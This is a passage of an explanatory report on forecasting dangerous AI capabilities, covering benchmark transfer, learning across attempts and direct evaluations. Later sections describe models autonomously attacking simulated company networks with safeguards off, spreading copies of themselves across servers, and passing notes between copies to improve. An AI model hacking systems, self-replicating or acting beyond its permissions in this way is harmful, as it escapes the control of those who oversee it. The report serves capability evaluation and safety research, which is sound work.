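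The results at different reasoning efforts support this reading. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium up. More reasoning apparently made up for some of the lost memory, although the adapter scores were too close to 100% to differ much.

Someone judging danger needs to know what a model can do with the software that users and attackers have. When Sol's official score was 7.8%, millions of people were already using agents that kept their reasoning, so the score understated what those agents could do. The standard harness is still more useful for comparing models released at about the same time. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 20 points above Gemini 4 Argon on it, while their adapter scores are 2.5 points apart.

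### When developers prepare for a novelty test

Scores on the older ARC puzzles rose once people knew the format. In 2020 the winner of the first contest solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best contest score was 53.5%, mainly because entrants kept training their models during the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the winning score on the harder second version as 24.03%, from a small model that relied heavily on computer-generated practice puzzles. Faisal reports that a year later Yi-Chia Chen's system reached 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%.

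These systems run offline, and some are tiny by current standards. One model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It needed about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle and cost a small fraction of a cent. Combined with the 2025 winner, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

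Nobody would expect these puzzle solvers to break into a company or rent a server, so their ARC scores measure only depth. Chollet's formula accounts for this by putting priors in the denominator, but the leaderboards don't adjust for how much preparation went into a system.

Systems built for the games have also begun to score about as high as general-purpose models. ARC Prize gave the top award in the first stage of its ARC-AGI-3 contest, which ended on 30 June, to Tufa Labs for "The Duck", a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running code. By December Tufa Labs had reached 72.56% in the offline contest, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% with the standard harness. The two scores come from different sets of games and different rules, but they are close enough to show that systems with very different abilities can score similarly. Tufa Labs built its entry to play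 these games, while Astra can also write software and break into networks.

Large general models may have had practice too. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could ask a model to generate millions of new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that leading models had such preparation for the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly matched numbers to colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code.

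ARC-AGI-3 is better protected. Few of its games are public, and the private ones deliberately use different mechanics. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many similar games Astra practised on, so it is unknown how much of its 99.9% score reflects general adaptability. Keeping the whole format secret would be safer. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) mentions a set of puzzles from a game that Epoch AI has never named. Models have improved on those puzzles too, though their developers are unlikely to have trained them on the game, which is modest evidence that some of the progress is general.

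A novelty test is therefore most trustworthy soon after launch, before developers can prepare for it. But in ARC-AGI-3's first months every model scored below 1%, so the scores barely distinguished them. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. A new test prevents preparation for a while, but its scores can't be used to extend the trend from the old one.

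A model that scores low on a novelty test may still be dangerous. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough background knowledge and can check exactly whether an answer is right. Much of hacking meets both conditions. If the paper is right, a developer could train a model to be dangerously good at hacking while it still failed at unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 scores are more relevant to whether an agent could survive in environments it wasn't trained for, although renting servers and passing identity checks are very different from solving puzzles on coloured grids.

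### Learning from one attempt to the next

An ARC-AGI-3 player has to learn within a single game, but an agent in use may face the same kind of task hundreds of times. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether models improve with that kind of repetition. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a long board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that the game is obscure enough for models not to have memorised it, and that it relies on cards and needs very little spatial reasoning, so poor vision shouldn't hold them back. A model plays repeatedly, taking notes, and the testers check whether its score rises.

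Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found little evidence that models learn from experience. The models tested showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and remained far below expert players, according to a summary of the work by Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou. Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 from the same month suggest that models could learn within a game when they kept their memory, but they seem to have had more difficulty writing down lessons that helped in the next game.

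In October, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts at the board game by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. Such scores are impressive but hard to interpret as learning. A model might spot the card in its first game and have no room left to improve, or it might discover the card in its tenth game and write it down, which is the kind of learning the benchmark is meant to measure. To tell these cases apart, testers need each attempt's score in sequence, not just the average.

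Learning during use matters for safety because most tests of dangerous abilities happen before a company releases a model. Epoch AI points out that such tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities if the model keeps improving afterwards. It could improve without any change to its weights, perhaps just by keeping better notes.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing some dangerous task on its first attempt, and each attempt leaves notes that add one percentage point to the next. Testers who make ten attempts and erase the notes each time have an 82% chance of seeing no success. If they keep the notes, they still have about a 50% chance of seeing none. On the 50th attempt, the model's chance of success is about 50%. Copies of a model can also share notes, so many agents working at once could get through 50 attempts quickly. Something similar happened on a small scale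 in the AI Security Institute's July runs, when later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind.

Testers can reduce the problem by keeping an agent's notes between attempts and measuring how fast its success rate rises. They can also repeat tests for dangerous abilities after release, using notes that agents have accumulated in real work. Both methods cover only as much experience as testers can reproduce, and an agent in use for months may accumulate far more.

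Epoch AI's July result suggests that this was still mostly a future problem, at least for board games. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, a benchmark of long practical tasks with room for trial and error, found more learning. It also reports that agents' learning speed seems to double about every three months across successive generations of leading models. If that pace held, learning would be sixteen times faster after a year, and a test that allowed for one model's learning would soon be much too short for its successors.

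## Transfer experiments and generalist agents

Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. An agent that learns from its own work gets better at that work, but it gets better at other tasks only if the learning transfers. If training on hard mathematics also makes a model better at operating a computer, a record mathematics score is also a warning that the model may be better at operating a computer. If it doesn't, the model's other abilities depend on what else its developer trained it on, which a mathematics score doesn't show.

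The strong general factor in score tables could come from transfer or from broad training. To separate the two, researchers train one model further on a single kind of task and compare its scores on other tasks before and after.

### Imitation and reward

This further training is usually either supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts.

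*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules changed between training and test. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave absolute directions such as "north" in training and relative directions such as "left" in the test.

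| Test with the changed rule | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, streets shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures are the share of single steps the model got right. Imitation left the model almost unable to navigate with the new directions, probably because it kept answering in compass points. Reinforcement learning helped every time, though the model still failed about 85% of hands in the card game. Chu and colleagues needed some imitation before reinforcement learning to get the model's answers into a consistent format.

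These are all cases of near transfer, since only one rule changed. Predicting hacking ability from mathematical ability would require transfer between much less similar tasks.

### From mathematics to other exams

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains in other fields. They then trained Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model, only on mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised its average mathematics score from 27.7 to 53.8, its coding score from 29.7 to 40.6, and its graduate-level science score from 42.6 to 57.7. Training by imitation helped almost as much in science, but it lowered the coding score to 21.9 and the instruction-following score from 69.2 to 42.3.

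Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a transferability index, which divides the average percentage gain on other benchmarks by the average percentage gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, the index on other kinds of reasoning was about 80%. Most of that transfer comes from one planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4.

That jump is probably not a real gain in planning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) and found that the same model already scored 54.3 on the planning benchmark before any training. The starting score in 2025 was most likely low because the untrained model gave its answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read. With 54.3 as the starting point, the index falls from about 80% to about 14%.

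The same problem can exaggerate gains within mathematics. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports training a small model to produce mathematical counterexamples. With reinforcement learning, the model's score on the competition problems in MATH-500 rose from 13% to 65%. On the school problems in GSM8K, where the untrained model already formatted its answers correctly, it rose only from 83% to 88%.

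Cheng and colleagues also gave the same mathematics training to Google's Gemma-3-12B. The two models often changed in opposite directions.

| Score before and after mathematics training | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Coding | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
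| Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Deciding which requests to refuse | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

The model that gained more in mathematics got worse at tool use, the row closest to what an autonomous agent does. Cheng and colleagues explain such results by saying that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses each of the strategies it already has. Performance on another task improves if the strategies the model now uses more often work there, and declines if the task needs a strategy it now uses less.

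In their tests, Qwen used an average of 2.66 different approaches to each question after training, down from 3.24. This loss of variety can matter to an attacker who is free to retry. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, training raised Qwen's single-try score from 16% to 33% but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 tries from 90% to 83%. That drop is only two problems out of 30, and both figures rose on one puzzle that the untrained model rarely solved. Still, a single-try score is not a reliable guide to what a model can do with a thousand tries.

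Transfer into mathematics seems much easier than transfer out of it. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes training a small Qwen model in one of four fields at a time. The model gained about 20 points on MATH-500 whichever field it trained in, but its logic and puzzle scores hardly moved unless it trained on logic or puzzles. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that rewarding good answers to ordinary chat prompts raised mathematics scores nearly as much as mathematics training did. If almost any training raises a model's mathematics score, a higher score is poor evidence of which other abilities have improved.

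### From exams to agents

An agent has to act, look at the result and act again, rather than give a single answer as in an exam. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report for the language model AliceAI, describes a test of whether skill at exams is enough for this. The developers trained a version of the model on difficult reasoning problems without any examples of tool use, then gave it and a Qwen model the same introductory training in agent work. Their version did substantially worse than Qwen on most agent benchmarks. When they added examples of tool use to the earlier training, most of the gap closed, and on some tasks their model matched or beat Qwen.

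Even agent training may not carry over to other agent work. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models by reinforcement learning in one of five simulated environments and tested them in all five. The larger of their two models, with 7 billion parameters, gained an average of 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3 points in the others. Transfer was much better within an environment. Training on easy tasks in a simulated web shop raised the score on hard ones from 17% to 78%.

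Scores in unfamiliar environments changed little on average, but some rose or fell sharply. Training on search questions raised the web-shop score from 29% to 47%, while training in a grid world lowered it to 10%. Xi and colleagues found that transfer depended on how much the background knowledge and available actions differed between environments. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that agents transfer better after training in environments that show them a lot of information and require complex planning.

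A model that manages short tasks can also fail at longer ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model trained on four-action workflows failed on longer ones, while models trained on sixteen-action workflows completed them reliably.

The best evidence for broad transfer comes from a much larger model. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 coding tasks. Its scores rose on all six benchmarks they tried, four of which came out after they had collected the training tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which includes system administration and security, it went from 67% to 82% in a harness it had not trained with. On SWE-Marathon, where models build whole systems over several hours,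 it went from one success in 20 to five. The SWE-Marathon result alone could be luck, but the combined improvement across the benchmarks is very unlikely to be.

Mehta and colleagues compared the model's attempts before and after training and concluded that it had learned better ways of finishing work more than new facts. After training, it kept track of every requirement and tested its program against those requirements instead of against its own code. Those habits would help an agent at almost any long task. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, so they have an interest in finding that the training works. All six benchmarks also involve computer work. The researchers cite their earlier study, in which training on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a coding score from 20.5% to 26.3%, which shows transfer between somewhat less similar tasks.

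An agent can also improve while its exam scores stay about the same. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated household tasks, after a stage of imitation, left a model's mathematics and science scores roughly unchanged. Forecasters who follow only exams would miss this kind of progress.

### One network for hundreds of tasks

Another way to study breadth is to build a single agent for many tasks and test it on new ones. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) introduced the best-known early attempt, DeepMind's Gato. It used one network with one set of weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind converted data from 604 tasks into the kind of sequences that language models process, and trained the network to produce the right output for each.

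Gato showed that one network can learn hundreds of unrelated skills. But its developers had supplied training data for all 604 tasks, so the number is evidence of breadth, not adaptability. *RoboCat* (2023) followed most of Gato's training procedure, and its agent needed between 100 and 1,000 human demonstrations to learn each new task with a real robot.

DeepMind's SIMA 2 could complete some tasks in new games without any demonstrations. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes training a small Gemini model to play in ten virtual worlds using the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. The team then tested it in two games it had not trained on, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft. In Minecraft it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor. People who had never played these games succeeded on their first try at 32% of a sample of the tasks in ASKA and 19% in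 Minecraft, and the team judged that SIMA 2 was approaching that level.

This ability came from the game training. Without it, Gemini models succeeded at only 3% to 7% of tasks in the ten training worlds, so knowing about the world was not enough to act in it. The training also lowered the model's exam scores by 8% in coding, 15% in mathematics and 20% in science, relative to where they started. The team calls this a minor regression, though the drop in science seems more than minor.

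SIMA 2 also improved in ASKA by practising there, with another Gemini model judging recordings of its attempts. Its average rating eventually passed the threshold for success on the whole set of practice tasks. An agent that can learn this way needs less transfer, because it can practise the skills it lacks in the new environment, provided it can tell whether it has succeeded.

### General-purpose models that control robots

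By late 2026, language models sold for general use could control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test with a simulated humanoid that has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

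GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a moving cart, and walking to a goal. Every other model also reached the goal in every walking episode. On the other six tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

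Such results depend heavily on the interface. In July, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that models controlling a simulated robot arm directly completed at most 5.5% of tasks, and none got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. The same models did much better when they gave high-level commands to a separate network trained to move the robot. The July and November tests used different set-ups, so the gap between their results doesn't measure four months of progress.

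The pace of progress is easier to judge from a test that stayed the same. The robotics company XDOF had models control a real two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, 41.2%. The newer model could also tie a knot and unfold a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in the test.

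Controlling a body this way is still extremely slow. In the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), 30 seconds of simulated walking took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours, with the simulation paused during each call. This delay limits robot control much more than hacking, which doesn't require the rapid corrections needed to keep a body upright.

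None of these robot tests is a controlled transfer experiment. Outsiders don't know how much robot data a model trained on, so they can't tell whether its skill transferred from other tasks or came from practice with robots. The tests do show that a model can apply its coding skill to an unfamiliar robot body after five tries, which is relevant to an agent that has to learn an unfamiliar computer system.

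### A theorem about general agents

Transfer would be less mysterious if every capable agent had to learn how its surroundings work. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result of this kind. They define a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. (The term has other uses. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also apply it to video generators and learned simulators.)

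The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state, and has at least two actions to choose from. For every goal made up of at most n steps, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Anyone who can observe which actions it chooses for different goals can then estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

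√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses choices between goals that exclude each other, such as getting a sticky door to open on more than 30 of 50 pushes or on at most 30. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so repeating the choice with other numbers narrows down how often the door opens.

If an event has a true probability of 50%, an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 51 steps must have a model that estimates this probability with an error of at most about 10 percentage points. For goals of up to 201 steps, the maximum error falls to about 5 points. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one still needs a model with an error of at most 14 points at 51 steps. Agents therefore need better knowledge of their environment to handle longer goals, even if they often fail.

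The requirement does not apply to agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be perfect without revealing anything about the transition probabilities. An exam with one answer per question is closer to this case than a week-long project is, so the theorem lets us infer little from a high exam score.

The theorem has several gaps as a guide to danger. It covers only environments the agent can see completely, whereas an intruder sees very little of a company's network. The agent's model is also specific to one environment, so an agent that must understand a game to win it may know nothing about renting servers. Richens and colleagues point out that even coping with changes to the same environment takes more knowledge than reaching new goals in it, because it requires knowing what causes what.

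The bound is also weak for rare events. For an event with a probability of 1%, the bound at 51 steps is about 2 percentage points, which is larger than the probability. A capable agent could therefore badly misjudge the chance of an unlikely event, such as setting off an alarm.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether the agent uses its model to plan, or which goals it will pursue. An agent with an accurate model of a network might use it to repair the network or to break in. ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra write down the rules of unfamiliar games. This was more direct evidence of a model in use, but it didn't show whether Astra would respect a limit its user had set.

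### Transfer that matters for autonomy

The gains in science and coding after mathematics training were measured on tests that don't require a model to act over many steps. They may help a forecaster guess how a model will score on an exam it hasn't taken. The most relevant results from the mathematics studies are for tool use, which improved in one model and got worse in the other. A jump in mathematics alone should therefore change a forecast of autonomous hacking very little.

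Mehta and colleagues' results deserve more weight because keeping track of requirements and checking one's own work are useful in long attacks as well as long software projects. Xi and colleagues' experiments are more relevant to an agent trying to survive outside human control. Such an agent would keep meeting new interfaces, and the small models in those experiments gained little from training when the interface changed. Practice in the new environment, as in SIMA 2 and the humanoid test, may matter more for that agent than transfer.

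Mathematics training made both of Cheng and colleagues' models worse at deciding which requests to refuse, although none of the training was about refusal. Training on an unrelated subject might likewise make a model more likely to take unauthorised actions. But refusing harmful requests is different from staying within one's permissions, so this result is only a reason to test for unauthorised action after any large round of training on something else.

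Nearly all the models that failed to transfer had fewer than 15 billion parameters, while the one that transferred most broadly had a trillion. The studies used different tasks, so size may not be the reason. If it is, gains from training on one kind of hard task will spread further in the largest models, and their depth scores will predict breadth better than the small-model experiments suggest. Repeating Xi and colleagues' experiment on a model the size of Kimi could test this.

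## Direct tests of dangerous abilities

Forecasters can only guess from score tables and transfer experiments whether a model can combine its skills to do a dangerous job. Testers can find out more directly by building a safe imitation of the job and having the model try it. For a cyberattack, they can have the model attack a network that nobody depends on and record how far it gets, rather than measuring skills that might help in an attack, as a general benchmark does.

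Some direct tests cover a single component of the harmful task, such as finding a flaw in one program. Others are end-to-end, so the model must do every step in one run and deal with the results of its own mistakes. The distinction matters for abilities with several parts. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as acquiring resources, making copies of oneself and adapting to new challenges. A model might pass a separate test of each and still fail to do all three in sequence.

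### Simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute has used component tests of hacking since 2023. It now has 95 puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In April 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview these puzzles and an end-to-end test called The Last Ones, the simulated network with a 32-step attack that would take human experts an estimated 20 hours.

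UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos scored similarly to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the puzzles at several levels of difficulty. The models differed more on the network attack. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18, not far ahead of Opus 4.6's overall average.

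Small differences in reliability at each step have a large effect over a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of them to finish 3 runs in 10, and at 98.4% to finish 6 in 10. The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos finished 6 of 10. A test of 95 puzzles could easily fail to detect a difference of two percentage points.

Component scores were a better predictor of how GPT-5.5 would perform on the institute's networks. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert puzzles and Mythos scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish one of the networks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

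The trend in component tests put the first 20-hour attack far too late. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that by mid-2025 models succeeded half the time on hacking tasks of just over an hour, and that this length doubled roughly every eight months. At that rate, going from one hour to 20 would take 4.3 doublings, or until spring 2028. Mythos finished its first 20-hour attack about two years earlier. The institute had called eight months an upper bound on the doubling time, so faster progress was possible, but the trend did not show how much faster it would be.

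The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. This network follows many of the practices that experts recommend to defenders, whereas the earlier ones had a weakness planted for models to find. Constantin gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs won | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
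| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, said its staff had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". They misjudged how soon a model would pass even though they had more experience with such tests than almost anyone.

The test conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe the public versions. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model extra access.

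The absence of defenders is probably the most important of these conditions. A model that can fail unnoticed for hours can retry as often as its budget allows, and retrying without penalty made the even system in the ten-step example almost certain to succeed. A real security team might have ended some of those 15-hour attacks early.

Twelve wins in twelve runs are strong evidence of a high success rate on Zero Energy, since even the low end of the 95% interval is about 74%. But all the runs used one network, and a company with different software might be easier or harder to attack.

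Three broader measures differed in how well they would have predicted that Astra would win every time and Sol never. Astra led Sol narrowly on the ECI and by a wide margin on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, but ranked below Sol on Artificial Analysis's test of professional work. The large gap on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games fits what the institute saw on the network, where the Astra models tested their own guesses about how things worked, and made new tools or fixed broken ones when they needed them. This behaviour was new compared with the institute's tests on earlier networks. These results give some support to measures of adaptability, but two versions of Astra and one older model from the same company are too few to establish whether such measures predict success on the network.

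The institute expects to test models from other companies, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 would be an informative choice. Bogaart and colleagues give it an ECI score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, and it also did better on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. If it failed on Zero Energy under the same conditions, both measures would have ranked the two models wrongly.

### Self-replication in parts and as a whole

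Researchers began testing the separate steps of self-replication before they tested the whole process. The AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) has 20 groups of tasks in four areas: getting hold of a model's weights, getting computing power, installing a copy, and keeping it running. On 11 of these groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

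Those models were best at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing a copy and keeping access to the machine. A total score of 60% is therefore a poor guide to a model's chance of completing every stage. Even a model with a 60% chance at each of the four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time without retries. The AI Security Institute warned that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate.

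In May 2026 the research group Palisade published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues), an end-to-end test in which models had to break into a deliberately weak server and set up a working language model there. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Took control of the server | Copied the model's files | Got the copy working |
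|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

How often a model broke into the server poorly predicted how often it completed the whole task. Opus 4 broke in every time, so a test of that step alone would have saturated in May 2025 and shown none of the later progress. Of the two Qwen models, the one that broke in more often produced fewer working copies.

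The obstacle also changed. Opus 4 mostly failed at copying the files. Opus 4.5 copied them well, but got a copy to respond in only 6 of the 26 runs in which it started one. Fixing the first weakness raised overall success by 10 points, while fixing the second raised it by 65. A forecaster who had seen only the first improvement would have expected much slower progress.

RepliBench gave some warning. Its best scores had passed 60% by summer 2025, while Opus 4 and GPT-5, both recent models at the time, produced working copies in only 6% and 0% of Palisade's runs. Models did not reach high success rates on the full task until Opus 4.6, about half a year later. But the two tests pose different problems, and nothing in the RepliBench scores would have suggested a gap of six months rather than two years.

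Palisade also let one model, Qwen3.6-27B, continue from machine to machine. Starting from a single prompt, it spread through three more servers, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The model knew where to find the servers, and each had one easy flaw, no defences and a powerful graphics chip. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines on the open internet is probably the main bottleneck, but their "end-to-end" test left out that step. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered replication less urgent for now than ransomware and stolen passwords.

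The latest test, from Anthropic, is Zhou and Freeman's (2026) *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which studied self-replication on cheap household devices as well as servers. A model with 9 billion parameters could get a language model running on 8 of 9 kinds of hardware, but models of up to 30 billion parameters made mistakes when they had to combine the steps. The open-weight GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed a simplified version of the whole process. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match that by the end of 2026.

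华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight target machines in four of five runs and seven in the other. It also reports that passing troubleshooting notes from one generation of copies to the next raised the installation success rate from 45% to as much as 84%.

Critics dispute whether this was self-replication. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports their objections that the experiments were simplified and that the controlling model ran elsewhere. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. In its tests, GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model with 8 billion parameters.

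The objection about control also applies to the Claude results in Palisade's table, because those models installed a copy of Qwen while they themselves stayed on Anthropic's servers, where the company could have switched them off. The Qwen models copied their own weights, so the objection does not apply to them. Under the strict definition, the best result in the table therefore falls from 81% to 33%.

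### Attacks on real software

Simulated networks and weak servers are artificial, so tests on software that people use are a useful check. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, GLM 5.3 worked offline and without human input, and its attacks could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. It failed against Chrome, though Bogaart and colleagues think better prompting or a stronger model might work.

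This result depended more on depth in one skill than on breadth. The model did not have to find its way through a network or keep anything running afterwards. It also started from published security fixes, which were a large hint. Attacks of this kind used to require a lot of time and expertise, or special access to the leading closed models.

Models do much worse without such hints. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes tests by Booz Allen, an American consulting firm. Nearly every model scored close to the maximum on a flaw that testers had planted, but all nine scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of production software. The contrast is a reason to distrust high scores on planted flaws, though the zeros could also mean that the real flaw was unusually hard.

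The age of the flaws in a test also matters. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The difference may be partly because Astra saw the older flaws in training and partly because the newer ones are harder.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, compared Astra and Sol on a test built from real systems. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%). On the Zero Energy network, Astra won every run and Sol won none. A forecaster who had only the two percentages could have guessed that Astra would do better on the network, but could not have known that a gap of about this size would separate success from failure.

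### What company thresholds ask for

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the abilities for which they promise extra precautions. The definitions of these abilities differ in how much breadth they require. A model can meet OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber ability in either of two ways.

The first ability, exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, requires depth in one skill and some breadth within that field, since OpenAI asks for attacks "of all severity levels". The second, carrying out a novel attack given only a high-level goal, requires competence at every step, so scores on single puzzles are weak evidence that a model can do it.

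The AI Security Institute says its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both versions of Astra. Zero Energy is mainly evidence for the second alternative, since it tested a complete attack on one simulated network with no planted route. It is much weaker evidence for the first, which concerns many real systems, and Astra failed most of the challenges on Irregular's test. Astra needs to meet only one of the two alternatives for the rating to be right.

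OpenAI had placed Sol one level lower, at "High", before its August warning about Astra. The institute's December results also show a divide between Sol and Astra. OpenAI's internal tests of the dangerous ability correctly predicted the result of an outside test almost four months before it became public.

Thresholds for AI research describe a job rather than a single skill. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" level requires either a superhuman research agent or a sustained fivefold speed-up in progress from one generation of models to the next. Anthropic's 2024 policy set its threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically speeding up AI progress. A model could therefore reach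 OpenAI's "High" level with a few strong skills, but it would need a broad range of skills to meet Anthropic's threshold for replacing a junior researcher.

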